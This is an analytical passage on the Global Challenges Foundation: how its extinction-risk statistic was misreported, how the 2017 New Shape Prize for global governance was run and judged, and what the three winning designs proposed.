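Economists still include extinction risk in discount rates. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that they must, because people can partly or even fully offset their own mortality by having children but cannot offset human extinction this way. In their model, a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient and reduces their incentive to invest in avoiding it. If they are right, an alarming estimate of extinction risk could discourage the precautions the Oxford group wanted.

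### From a suggestion to a fact

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, reconstructed the error in an email to a journalist whose article never ran. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman (2016) writes that the body of the report said the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a verb he finds technically accurate but misleading. The report then repeated the sentence in a full-page pull-quote, followed by the car-crash comparison and the condition "if this estimate is correct", which presented the assumption as an estimate.

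Meyer's article of 29 April centred on the comparison but left out the condition. He wrote that Stern had estimated the yearly risk and that the foundation estimated a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century. He also presented the figure as the risk of extinction from climate change or accidental nuclear war. He was wrong to include climate change, because Stern had meant δ to cover disasters that had little to do with it.

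Other outlets added mistakes of their own:

- By 1 May, Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* was attributing the 0.1 per cent to the foundation.
- On 4 May, Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, told Fortune's readers that one in 120 was 1.2 per cent and called the publisher the "Global Challenges Forum".
- In BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*, the source of the figure had become "scientists", who thought it might be as high as 0.2 per cent.

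Meanwhile a critic on Tumblr had looked up the Stern Review and posted what Sandman calls a scathing critique. The critic pointed out that Stern had assumed the number for a modelling exercise about future generations and had never offered it as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project responded with an errata post in which it accepted the main point, conceded that it should have been clearer and linked to the critique. It also got The Atlantic to rewrite the article and add a note that the earlier version had treated a modelling assumption as a vetted scholarly estimate. The note gave the number as ".01", which is ten times too high.

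Not every copy was corrected. Fortune's article was still online in April 2026 with the claim intact, and the Naharnet reprint keeps Meyer's original wording. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a later post on the effective altruism movement's forum, still mistakenly describes the 0.1 per cent as Stern's estimate.

### How much the error mattered

The critic and the authors agreed on what had happened but disagreed about how far the distortion was motivated. The evidence points more to carelessness than to deceit. The authors said elsewhere in the report that nobody could robustly estimate the yearly risk of extinction, and a group that meant to mislead would hardly have included that statement or the condition in the pull-quote. Still, they gave a full page to their most startling number, and apparently nobody checked what it meant. That is a serious lapse in a report about risk, and the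 critic deserves credit for finding it.

Sandman thinks the authors did as much to correct the mistake as anyone could reasonably expect, and that the mistake did little harm to their argument. People wear seat belts although they know a crash on any given trip is unlikely, so they have reason to prepare for unlikely catastrophes too, whether or not anyone can calculate the odds.

He is right about the case for taking some precautions. But the statistic was also meant to rank extinction above a familiar danger on which governments already spend heavily, and that ranking depends entirely on the number. The foundation's 2015 figures for infinite impact, excluding artificial intelligence, add up to only about 0.14 per cent. With that figure, an American would be about six times as likely to die in a car crash as in an extinction event, which reverses the headline. No firm number can replace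 either figure, and *Extinction of the human species* stresses how deep the uncertainty is.

The report contained the material for a sounder comparison. Two plagues in two thousand years make one global catastrophe per thousand years, which happens to give the same 0.1 per cent chance a year and 9.5 per cent chance per century. If such an event kills 15 per cent of humanity, a typical person's chance of dying in one is about 1.4 per cent over a century, roughly the same as the lifetime risk of dying on the world's roads. This estimate is crude because two cases are very few, historians dispute the toll of Justinian's plague, antibiotics now cure the disease, and nuclear weapons have added a danger that did not exist in the Middle Ages. But it is based on actual events and supports a claim strong enough for the report's purpose.

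Sandman has another objection, which would apply even if the figure had been correct. In his experience, people judge a risk to be large because they are already upset about it, rather than becoming upset because they learn it is large, so teaching them statistics achieves very little. He says that Americans took to seat belts more from fear of a fine, and from wanting to set their children an example, than from fear of death. People also feel they can do nothing about global catastrophes, so a more frightening number may only make them look away. This is a difficulty for the foundation, because publicising the risks is one of its main tasks.

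In August 2016 the foundation published the first of its quarterly reports, which Farquhar again co-wrote. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016) argue in *Resetting the frame* that the risks deserve attention for their potential damage alone, even if their probability seems low. This argument needs no estimate of the chance of extinction, so it could not repeat the spring report's mistake. But like Szombatfalvy's original rule, it does not rank the risks.

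## How the New Shape Prize was run and judged

On 24 November 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation offered US$5 million for a detailed design of a better system of global decision-making, which Szombatfalvy's book had lacked. This was about SEK 46 million at the time, or 9 per cent of Szombatfalvy's original gift. The contest's full title was the Global Challenges Prize 2017: A New Shape, but most people called it the New Shape Prize. In its online *Library*, the foundation describes it as the world's largest social sciences competition.

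The New Shape Prize was an inducement prize, in which a sponsor announces a reward in advance for solving a stated problem. Such a prize works best when everyone can see whether somebody has solved the problem. Nobody can test a new system of global governance before states adopt it, so the foundation had to rely on written criteria and a jury.

### The task and the criteria

The foundation's press release, *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016), argued that the system of governance that had developed since the Second World War could no longer deal with cross-border risks. Entrants had to design a way for the world to make decisions about climate change, other serious environmental harm, extreme poverty, and armed conflict, including the danger from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also had to account for population growth, as the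 UN then expected there to be 11 billion people by 2100.

This list closely follows Szombatfalvy's book. It leaves out pandemics and artificial intelligence, both of which the foundation's 2015 and 2016 reports had covered. However, entrants did have to explain how their model would manage emerging risks as well as current ones.

The foundation did not want remedies for single problems, such as a plan for a carbon tax, but a plan for a body able to agree on one might have qualified. Entrants could propose something entirely new or a reform of existing institutions. Either way, states had to be able to carry it out in the foreseeable future, so the major powers, the wider international community and a good part of the public would have to accept it. Mats Andersson, the foundation's vice-chairman, gave a horizon of 10 to 15 years in *How to Manage Global Catastrophic Risk* (2017), a Brookings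 Institution panel discussion that the foundation helped fund.

Anyone could enter, alone or in a group, in any of the UN's six official languages. AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017*, a copy of the call for entries, gives the word limits: 1,000 words for an abstract, 5,500 for the model and 2,750 for an argument that it met the criteria. There were seven of these, which also appear in another copy, Fundit's *New Shape Prize*:

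1. **Core values.** Decisions had to serve the good of all humankind and respect the equal value of every person. A council that served only its richest members would fail.
2. **Decision-making capacity.** The model had to avoid crippling delays. In the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution for years.
3. **Effectiveness.** It needed some means of making sure that decisions were carried out. Treaties often fall short here, as Szombatfalvy had complained.
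4. **Resources and financing.** It needed enough people and money, and its members had to share the cost fairly.
5. **General security.** It had to guarantee international security, keep disputes from turning into war, protect nations and ethnic groups from outside attack and help them settle internal disputes fairly. No existing organisation can do all this.
6. **Flexibility.** Its members had to be able to revise its structure. The UN Charter is a poor model here, since an amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.
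7. **Accountability and transparency.** People had to be able to see how decision-makers used their power and hold them responsible. The model also had to include a way to cancel decisions that went beyond its mandate.

The last criterion addresses the danger that the wrong people might gain control of a very powerful world body, a danger Szombatfalvy had treated too lightly in his book.

Several of the criteria conflict with one another or with the need for the major powers' consent. A body that could compel the United States or China to disarm would do well on effectiveness and security, but neither government would be likely to join. A voluntary body would attract them more easily but would share the weakness of treaties. The foundation told entrants that it expected trade-offs and would assess how well they handled them. But the call did not give the criteria weights, so entrants could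 not know whether the jury would prefer a strong body that few states would accept or a weak one that most would.

### From registration to the final

At the Brookings event on 15 February 2017, Andersson said that the contest had about 4,000 entrants from 150 countries. They must have only registered an interest, since submissions opened that day. In a later email, which OccupySF's *New Shape Prize 2017* reproduces, the foundation said that more than 10,500 individuals and teams had registered. It received 2,702 entries from 122 countries, about one for every four registrations.

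The foundation had planned to close the contest on 24 May 2017 and announce the results that November. It was still looking for entrants on 6 June, when Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government held an information session about the prize, *Want $5m to save the world?* (2017). Submissions closed in September, and the foundation made the awards in May 2018, six months late.

Arthur Dahl, a retired UN environment official and one of the winners, describes the selection in *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*. Regional panels went through all the entries, and a global panel then chose the semi-finalists and finalists. If every entrant had used the full 9,250 words, the entries would have totalled 25 million words, which would take one person about 1,700 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

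Accounts of the number of semi-finalists differ. Dahl recalls about a hundred, the campaign group Democracy Without Borders reported around 60, and Len Fisher (2018), a University of Bristol physicist who was a finalist, gives 68 in *Global challenges*. Fisher's figure is the most plausible because the foundation's online collection contains 64 proposals, including the winners.

The panels sent 14 entries to the final, although Fisher says there was room for 20. Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance at the University of Massachusetts Boston, chaired the final jury. *Professor Maria Ivanova Served as Chair of Jury for a $5 million*, a post on her university's McCormack Speaks blog, counts nine jurors, while Dahl names eight. The jurors included Anote Tong, a former president of Kiribati, and Folke Tersman, a philosopher at Uppsala University. At least four of the eight Dahl names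 had worked on the environment or conservation. Dahl lists none as a specialist in weapons or military affairs, which is odd given how much the fifth criterion demanded.

Ivanova had some ties to the sponsor. She had spoken alongside Andersson at the Brookings event, and the foundation's annual report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* (2018), lists her as an ambassador. Neither fact suggests that she favoured any entrant.

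Each finalist defended their proposal to the jury in private. The public part took place at the New Shape Forum, a three-day conference that the foundation opened on 27 May 2018 in a former brewery in Stockholm, with more than 200 participants. Michael Møller, then head of the UN Office at Geneva, welcomed the focus on "shapes" in his opening speech, *Global Challenges Foundation New Shape Forum* (2018). Dahl reports that Møller thought the changes of the past 70 years had left the UN unfit for present challenges. The finalists then had five minutes each to present their ideas, in talks that Fisher describes as potentially worth a million dollars a minute.

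Participants spent most of the next two days in workshops on new institutions, reforms of existing ones and approaches outside traditional politics. One panel had pointed out that even the moderate proposals in the Commission on Global Governance's 1995 report had had little effect, which gave participants good reason to discuss how to get a proposal adopted.

### What reached the shortlist

The *New Shape Prize Library* on the foundation's website sorts the shortlisted entries into eight groups, including economic models, community models and trade models. Of the 62 different titles, 37 are in the groups for UN reform and new models of global governance. Some of the others, such as a plan for redistributing refugees and a scheme for trading personal data, are far from a general system for making decisions about global risks. The panels evidently interpreted the task broadly, which fits the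 foundation's offer of smaller awards for promising partial solutions.

*World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks* (2018), an entry in the UN reform group, proposed a new intergovernmental organisation or UN body to research, monitor and manage global and existential risks and related emerging technologies. This would have filled a gap in the foundation's list of risks, but the entry did not reach the final.

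Fisher's *Insurance-based Global Governance* (2018) proposed that countries pay premiums to a new institution, which would insure them against global catastrophes, advise them, and help finance joint projects to reduce the risks. A few countries could try it first. Fisher wanted an institution that could act quickly and stay out of the UN's power struggles. He was mainly concerned that the risks interact, so that a failure in one part of the world's economic and ecological network can spread to the rest with little warning.

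Insurance moves money from people who have escaped a loss to people who have suffered one, so after a catastrophe that struck every country at once, hardly anyone would be left to pay. Fisher's institution would therefore have to do most of its good in advance, by giving governments a financial reason to reduce the danger. He thinks the proposal failed partly because the judges associated an insurance company with profit, though he had stressed that he did not mean a profit-making one. He also concedes that he never got his point about interacting risks across to them, because he had not yet worked it out clearly himself.

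Established campaigners for world government entered too. Andreas Bummel, the director of Democracy Without Borders, reached the semi-finals with a proposal for a world legislature made up of an assembly of states and a parliament elected by the world's citizens.

### Three awards and 3.2 million missing dollars

On 29 May 2018, Andersson announced three winning entries, which received $600,000 each. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Maja Groff and Dahl proposed a rewritten UN Charter. Natalie Samarasinghe wanted to bring businesses, voluntary organisations and young people into the UN's decision-making, and Soushiant Zanganehpour designed an online system for citizens to deliberate with the help of AI. In Fisher's view, the winners were those who best convinced the judges that they had a practical way to make decisions fairer.

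The awards totalled $1.8 million, or 36 per cent of the $5 million on offer. The call had said that the foundation would distribute this sum "in its entirety" among the shortlisted entries, with at least $1 million for "the most distinguished entry or entries". Going by the published record, the foundation did not distribute the full sum, but it arguably met the $1 million minimum, since the three winners together received more than that.

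Neither the foundation nor anyone who reported on the award seems to have explained why the amount changed. Andersson's foreword to the 2018 annual report gives the total as $1.8 million without mentioning the original figure. Dahl writes only that the foundation "decided to award" that amount. Democracy Without Borders noticed the difference but did not explain it.

The jury may have found too few entries good enough. The six unused places in the final are weak evidence for this. The foundation may also have preferred to spend the money on developing the ideas further. In his foreword, Andersson says that the foundation would fund working groups for this purpose, but he gives no budget for them and does not say that their funding came out of the prize fund. Even if it did, the promise would still be unfulfilled, because the call had treated support for the winning ideas as a separate commitment.

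Participedia's *Global Challenges Foundation* (2019) describes the Educators' Challenge as a further call for entries, for better ways to engage students and the wider public in discussions of global governance. Money for that contest also could not count as a payment to the New Shape Prize's shortlisted entries. It is therefore unknown what happened to the remaining $3.2 million. Split equally, it would have given each of the other eleven finalists about $290,000.

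At the Stockholm forum, the foundation invited applications for working groups, and it chose five to make the ideas operational, legitimate and viable, according to Common Home of Humanity's *Global Challenges Foundation*. Common Home of Humanity received one of the five places despite having reached the final without winning, so the foundation was willing to look beyond the jury's choices. The International Environment Forum, an association that Dahl led, reports that the winners who wanted a new UN Charter also used the foundation's support to enlarge their team.

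According to *The New Shape Process (NSP)* (2018), a project page on the Paris Peace Forum's website, the groups had four months to develop their models. The groups then presented their models at the first Paris Peace Forum, which President Emmanuel Macron of France convened on 11–13 November 2018. The Paris Peace Forum (2023) describes itself as an annual meeting where governments, companies and other bodies discuss and promote solutions to problems of global governance. It gave the groups a prominent audience but had no power to adopt their models. The foundation published the proposals in its *Quarterly Report #7* (2018) that November. In February 2019, Dahl's group presented its proposal to an outside review panel, according to the International Environment Forum. The foundation stayed in contact with the group until at least October 2019, when they met in Stockholm to discuss follow-up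 work.

### Whether an essay contest can find a good institution

Soon after the judging, Kyle Evanoff criticised the contest in *Rise of the Prize*, a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He did not oppose prizes in general. Governments and rich individuals have long used them to find help outside the usual circle of experts. In 1714 the British parliament offered money for a better way to find a ship's longitude, and in 1795 Napoleon offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food.

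His modern example is the Ansari XPRIZE, which opened in 1996. It offered $10 million to the first privately financed team to build a reusable spaceship that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams took part and spent more than $100 million in total, and one met the conditions in 2004. The sponsor paid only for success, and judges could verify success without evaluating the spacecraft designs.

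Evanoff thinks that a good prize needs a goal at the edge of what is possible and an objective test of whether someone has reached it. An essay contest relies entirely on its judges' opinions, and even first-rate judges make mistakes about unfamiliar, untested ideas. As a result, the results can often be suspect and the money can go to the wrong people.

The New Shape Prize had a serious problem because its jurors had to assess how well each model could be expected to meet the criteria, which meant predicting how governments would behave under institutions that did not exist. The winners had only to make a good case that their models would work, whereas Lindbergh had to land in Paris to collect the $25,000 prize for the first nonstop flight from New York.

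Better judging could have removed some of the arbitrariness. For its own open contest, the MacArthur Foundation's *100&Change Ensuring Level Playing Field* explains, the organisers defined what each mark from 1 to 5 meant, required written reasons and adjusted for strict and lenient judges. A common way to make that adjustment is

adjusted mark = (mark − judge's average) ÷ spread of that judge's marks

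Judges' marks can be adjusted for harshness or leniency by comparing each mark with that judge's own average and spread. If one judge's marks average 4.5 and another's average 2.5, each with a spread of half a mark, a 4 from the first judge becomes −1 and a 4 from the second becomes +3. The New Shape call described no such system. However, scoring rules only make judges more consistent. They don't ensure that a jury is right about questions such as whether China would accept a new UN Charter.

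Objective conditions do not prevent every dispute either. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand* reports that, in a later XPRIZE for new foods, the organisers withheld a $10 million grand prize from finalists who said they had met all the pass/fail criteria. XPRIZE replied that its documents made clear awards were not guaranteed. The finalists could at least argue that they had met the published conditions, while a losing New Shape entrant had no comparable grounds for complaint.

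The foundation might have come closer to a real test by paying a modest sum for the best designs and keeping the rest of the prize money for the first team to achieve something visible, such as persuading a group of governments to sponsor its proposal at the UN. However, that would have favoured small reforms, and the foundation wanted ambitious ones.

Evanoff's other criticism is that sponsors who take credit for a prize's benefits must also take responsibility for its harm, since a prize creates winners and losers long after the award. The Ansari XPRIZE helped start a private space industry, but the winning design led to a joint venture with Virgin Galactic, which by 2018 had lost a test pilot and had yet to fly a paying customer. (It began commercial flights in 2023.) Evanoff argues that if a New Shape model ever helped reorder world politics, the foundation would have to answer for the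 consequences. He wants sponsors to consult widely before, during and after a contest, and to let committees with varied membership set the goals and oversee the process.

Geopolitical upheaval seems unlikely, since a model could take effect only if governments adopted it, and they would then share the responsibility. Evanoff is more convincing when he says that the design of a prize is itself political. He mentions a British prize of £250,000 in 2012 for a plan to leave the euro. The foundation similarly asked how the world should make and enforce joint decisions, and its third criterion ruled out anyone who thought the world should not try to enforce them.

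Szombatfalvy argued for an open contest because human ingenuity had already eradicated diseases, reduced poverty and stabilised the hole in the ozone layer. He hoped the same creativity, applied to the world's decision-making, could help avert the greatest risks. The foundation also wanted to reach people outside the usual institutions and start an urgent debate at the highest levels about how the world manages global risks.

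Practitioners make a similar case for prizes in general. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Prize Philanthropy* (2021) points out that many foundations do not accept unsolicited proposals and leave decisions to their own staff, whereas a competition lets strangers apply and often brings in outside judges. Ordinary grants depend on somebody's judgement too, so Evanoff's objection to subjective assessment applies to much of philanthropy. According to *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026*, these contests suit a sponsor who knows what problem needs solving but not where the best solution will come from. The foundation was in that position. The guide also recommends prizes because they reward success instead of paying for untested solutions, an advantage the New Shape Prize lacked.

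The contest reached many people and drew entries from 122 countries, but Dahl's list of the finalists and their co-authors links none of them to a country in Africa or Asia. Some finalists were newcomers, including a Princeton student and a Romanian science fiction writer. Two of the three awards, however, went to people who already knew the international system well. Samarasinghe ran the United Nations Association in Britain, Dahl had been a senior official at the UN's environment programme, and Lopez-Claros had worked at the World Bank.

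## The three winning designs for global governance

The three winners of the Global Challenges Foundation's New Shape Prize disagreed about what was wrong with global governance. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Maja Groff and Arthur Dahl thought the United Nations lacked the power to make and enforce law. Natalie Samarasinghe thought governments excluded too many others from running the UN and gave it too much development work. Soushiant Zanganehpour saw nation states as the main obstacle and wanted citizens to work out policies online. Only Lopez-Claros, Groff and Dahl proposed anything like the supranational authority that Szombatfalvy had called for in his book.

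### A General Assembly that could pass laws

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which can do little more than make recommendations to governments. The Security Council can make decisions that bind them, but any one of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision.

*Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, by Dahl, Groff and Lopez-Claros, proposed a revised UN Charter under which the General Assembly could pass binding laws on security, peace and the global environment. Its members would review these powers every five years and could add to them. National legislatures would choose the representatives for the first eight years. Voters would elect at least half of them for the next eight years and all of them after that. Ordinary laws would need a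 majority of the representatives voting. Especially sensitive laws could need a larger majority, which in some cases would have to include two thirds of the representatives of the 19 most populous countries.

Keeping one vote per country in an assembly with such powers would give Nauru, with 13,000 people, as much say over binding law as China, with 1.4 billion. The prize entry therefore divided 758 seats by population, from 40 each for China, India and the United States to one each for the 40 smallest countries. It followed a plan that the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had drawn up around 1960.

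Two years later the winners preferred a different method, adapted from the geographer Joseph Schwartzberg. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Reforming the Central Institutions of the United Nations*, part of their Cambridge University Press book, give this formula:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

W is a country's share of the votes, P is its share of the world's population and C is its share of the world's economic output. M is the same for every member, 1/193 or 0.518 per cent. For C they average two measures of output, one at market exchange rates and one adjusted for local prices, because the adjusted measure gives poorer countries more weight. India's share comes to

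(17.885 + 5.404 + 0.518) / 3 = 7.936 per cent

The table compares the formula with the seats in the prize entry. All values are percentages, and the population and output figures are from 2017.

| Country | Population (P) | Output (C) | Votes, 2020 formula (W) | Seats, 2018 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.52 | 16.95 | 11.99 | 5.28 |
| United States | 4.35 | 19.98 | 8.28 | 5.28 |
| India | 17.89 | 5.40 | 7.94 | 5.28 |
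| Japan | 1.69 | 5.24 | 2.48 | 1.32 |
| Russia | 1.93 | 2.59 | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| United Kingdom | 0.88 | 2.82 | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| France | 0.90 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| Nigeria | 2.55 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 2.64 |
| Liberia | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The switch more than doubled China's weight and more than halved Nigeria's. It presumably made the plan more acceptable to the largest powers, though Russia, Britain and France would each still give up a veto for less than 2 per cent of the votes.

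Lopez-Claros and colleagues acknowledge the formula's faults. The membership term divides a third of all votes equally among countries, which they compare to the US Senate, where a citizen of Wyoming has about 70 times the weight of a Californian. They accept it mainly to win over small states. They also concede that giving rich countries extra votes could seem unjust, and that a government could lose influence by slowing its population growth or putting the environment ahead of economic growth. For these reasons they call the formula transitional, to be replaced when better measures of welfare and sustainability exist.

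### Courts, soldiers and money

An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council, and no member would have a veto. In the prize entry, the three most populous countries have permanent seats, the next 16 share eight rotating seats, and the Assembly elects the other 13 members. Important decisions need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other 16. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, the full book by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, keeps the 24 members and requires a two-thirds majority for important matters.

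The International Court of Justice can currently hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Under the revised Charter, every member would have to accept it. A government could challenge an Assembly law before the court but would have to obey the law in the meantime, unless the court or the Assembly excused it. If a government ignored a judgment, the Council and Assembly could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, send troops.

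The UN would have a standing force of 500,000 to one million volunteers and a reserve of up to 2.4 million. States would disarm in parallel, with two years of preparation and ten years of reductions. The prize entry would let each state keep the weapons it needs for self-defence. The book would let states keep only those needed for internal security, which is close to Szombatfalvy's wish to replace national armies.

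Dahl and colleagues took the danger of someone seizing control of a world army more seriously than Szombatfalvy had. No nationality could supply more than 3 per cent of the force, no base could normally hold more than 10 per cent of it, and no base could be in any of the eight most populous countries. A UN Bill of Rights would protect individuals against the UN itself, and a special chamber of the court would interpret it. These rules would make a coup by one country difficult but would do less against a lasting majority in the Assembly, which would control the budget and elect the judges.

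The funding looks thin. Each country would pay about 0.1 per cent of its GDP, which would have raised $75.5 billion in 2016, but the paper puts the cost of a force of 800,000 at $70 billion a year. That would leave $5.5 billion for everything else, unless governments kept up their existing contributions or agreed to the further taxes the paper suggests, such as one on currency transactions. The paper also forecasts large savings from disarmament, but those would go to national treasuries.

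### Getting past the permanent members

No amendment to the Charter can take effect without the consent of all five permanent members, so they would have to give up their veto voluntarily. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, calls formal amendment nearly impossible for this reason.

In case of a refusal, the winners would first press for a general conference to review the Charter under Article 109. If the permanent members blocked the result, the Assembly would try to remove the requirement for their consent from the amendment rules, either formally or by establishing a new practice. A formal change would need the same consent, so this step is unlikely to help. As a last resort, a majority of states would found a new organisation without the countries that refuse.

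In *Some Immediate Steps Forward* (2020), Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff describe how that might work. The new body, a "United World Organization", would raise more money than the UN, take over its secretariat and agencies, and leave the remaining governments to decide whether to join. They point out that a declaration at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco recognised a right to withdraw if an amendment won the necessary majority but was not ratified. They also cite agreements that went ahead without the initial consent of great powers, including the 1997 landmine ban, the International Criminal Court and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

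These precedents show that a coalition can create an institution without the great powers, but not that the institution can govern those powers. China, Russia and the United States remain outside the landmine treaty and the court, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. A landmine ban is still useful when some countries stay out, because its members lay fewer mines. A collective security system that excluded most of the world's nuclear weapons would be much less useful, and it could turn into an alliance against the states outside it.

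Lopez-Claros and colleagues also note that two of the three times states amended the Charter, some permanent members came to support the change only after the Assembly had proposed it. But those amendments mostly enlarged UN bodies, and none removed the veto.

Dahl and colleagues' better reply is that political feasibility changes. Almost nobody in 1938 would have expected a European Union, yet France and Germany began pooling control of coal and steel in 1951. They accept that it may take another disaster to persuade governments, and they want a plan ready in case it does. That is a reasonable case for drafting the Charter, but no reason to expect states to adopt it within the 10 to 15 years the foundation had in mind.

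### Businesses, charities and young people inside the UN

In *A Truly Global Partnership*, Samarasinghe (2018) treated Security Council reform as a distraction. She thought an attempt to rewrite the Charter would fail and, with so few principled leaders in office, might let governments dismantle what already existed. She looked for changes that governments could make without amending the Charter.

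Samarasinghe's model is the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments have shared decisions with employers and workers since 1919. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to its annual conference, and the delegates vote individually. She cites assessments that this arrangement makes decisions slower but helps the parties find compromises and carry them out sooner.

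She would extend the idea to all UN agencies, funds and programmes, with different groups. An agency with 193 member states would gain 64 businesses, 64 non-profit organisations and 64 youth organisations. Smaller governing boards would also double in size, so the World Food Programme's board of 36 states would gain 12 members of each kind.

Member states would elect the newcomers to an agency's general conference:

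1. A business would have to belong to the UN Global Compact, a scheme for companies that commit to principles on matters such as labour and corruption. A non-profit organisation would need existing UN accreditation. Youth organisations could be of either kind but could send only people aged 30 or under.
2. Candidates would register online, pay a fee that starts at $250 and agree to public assessment of their work.
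3. Each of the UN's five regional groups would nominate 20 candidates in each category, so that 100 candidates competed for 64 seats. Experts would publish any concerns about them.
4. A candidate would need two thirds of the states' votes to win a five-year term, and could serve two terms.

The enlarged bodies would keep their existing powers and also decide which of their agency's jobs someone else could do. Samarasinghe estimates that development work takes up about three quarters of UN funding and two thirds of its staff, although local organisations can often do it better and more cheaply. An agency that trained nurses, for example, could put the training out to tender, choose a local college, agree a timetable with the college and the people it would serve, and then support the college with money or staff until it could manage alone. The UN would keep the work that others can't easily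 take on, such as mediation and relief in complex emergencies. She expects the Security Council to matter less as more groups work to prevent crises.

This is a much more practical route than a new Charter, but the finances contain a serious mistake. Samarasinghe writes that ten companies with revenue of $5 billion each would raise $500 million by paying 0.01 per cent of it in dues, but the correct figure is $5 million. She makes the same error when she estimates that a fee on the market value of large companies in the Global Compact would bring in $64.5 billion, more than the whole UN system costs. At 0.01 per cent, it would bring in about $650 million. She would have to charge 1 per cent to reach her totals, and a company with $5 billion in revenue would then owe $50 million a year for a seat. The work could still be transferred with its existing funding, but fees from businesses would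 not solve the UN's financial problems at the rates she proposes.

Critics of business involvement in the UN worry about corporate capture, where companies use their seats to steer policy or public money towards themselves. Samarasinghe calls favouritism towards particular groups the biggest risk in her model. To limit it, she relies on the two-thirds vote, vetting, public ratings of members and contractors, and consultation at every stage.

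Companies couldn't outvote everyone else, since they would have 64 of 385 votes, or 17 per cent. A bigger problem is that a company could vote to put a task out to tender and then bid for it. Samarasinghe wants members who are not bidding to advise on procurement, but she sets no rule to keep likely bidders out of the earlier vote on whether to tender. The experts who vet candidates could only advise. A rule that nobody may bid for work they voted to release would deal with much of this.

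Governments could also gain control of the new seats. Because 65 of 193 states could block any candidate, an organisation that exposed abuses in many countries might never win a seat, while a compliant one with a friendly government's support would have a better chance. Candidates would first need UN accreditation, a process governments already use to keep out human-rights groups that criticise them.

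### Citizens and mayors on a blockchain

Zanganehpour wanted to build new institutions alongside the UN to compete with it. *AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation* (Zanganehpour, 2018) argues that leaders who answer to national electorates will rarely accept sacrifices for everyone's benefit, but that citizens working together across borders might.

A person would first get a digital identity recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is stored on many computers and is hard to alter. The identity would let people write proposals anonymously while the system counted each person only once. AI software would check facts, suggest improvements and estimate the costs of rival plans.

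Zanganehpour points to Pol.is, an existing online tool, as a way to find agreement in a large crowd. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements with support in several groups. For instance, if drivers and cyclists in a city disagreed about a road charge, the tool might reveal that most people in both groups would accept a charge that paid for buses.

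The most popular ideas would go to a "ministry of ideas" and then to a citizens' parliament, with one of each at every level from the city to the world. The parliaments would use liquid democracy, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to somebody they trust and take it back at any time. A global parliament of mayors could propose laws that a majority of the mayors' residents had approved. Software would pick suitable experts from around the world as paid jurors to settle disputes, and their rulings would bind anyone who had opted into the system.

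Zanganehpour would start with grants and trials in special zones, and later seek money from users, a new cryptocurrency and eventually taxes. He expects the institutions to gain authority as more people use them. He is much vaguer about how they would make decisions. He sets no quorum or majority for the citizens' parliaments, and he doesn't say whether the global one would count each person equally or give countries some weight of their own. He gives no calculation to support his claim that the system would be 1,000 times faster and cheaper than present methods.

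The whole design is vulnerable to the security problems of online voting. Zanganehpour responds to the threat of hacking by arguing that blockchain identities would make it far harder for bots to pose as people. A blockchain can protect a vote once it is recorded, but malicious software on a voter's phone could change the vote before then. A blockchain also can't detect coercion, such as a husband standing over his wife while she votes. And somebody must check that each identity belongs to one real person. The Estonian state does this for its e-Residency scheme, which Zanganehpour cites as similar technology. A global system would probably depend on governments too, including some that would like to invent voters or exclude opponents.

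His case for legitimacy relies on studies of citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands. Members came to trust one another more and accepted results they had argued against, because they thought the process was fair. This is good evidence for careful deliberation, but the organisers had recruited small groups largely by lot and given them months to study the question. An open website attracts whoever has the time and interest, and about two billion people still don't use the internet. The assemblies' results also did not win over the wider public easily. Voters in Ontario rejected their assembly's proposal in 2007, and British Columbia's failed in 2005 with 58 per cent of the vote when it needed 60.

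### A binding limit on emissions

Szombatfalvy thought treaties could not produce decisions such as a legal limit on the world's carbon dioxide emissions, recommended by scientists, with a share for each country.

Under the revised Charter, the Assembly could vote on a ceiling for carbon dioxide emissions as a law. China, the United States and India produce about half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but under the 2020 formula they would have only 28 per cent of the votes. If all three opposed the ceiling and every other country supported it, it would pass with 72 per cent. The Executive Council would then supervise the cuts, and a country that exceeded its share could face the court and sanctions.

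The ceiling could still fail if the Assembly treated it as especially sensitive and required two thirds of the votes of the 19 most populous countries. China and the United States would together hold more than a third of that group's votes, so they could block it. The proposal leaves open which laws would need this extra majority. Its sample articles define the Assembly's lawmaking powers only for peace and security, and according to the proposal, the environment would need a similar article.

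But the plan would most likely stall long before any vote. Large emitters would have to ratify a Charter that let other countries outvote them on energy policy, and the design needs that power to be effective. A replacement organisation without China and the United States could limit only its own members' emissions. Its members could put a carbon charge on imports from outside, as the European Union has begun to do, but they don't need a new world organisation for that.

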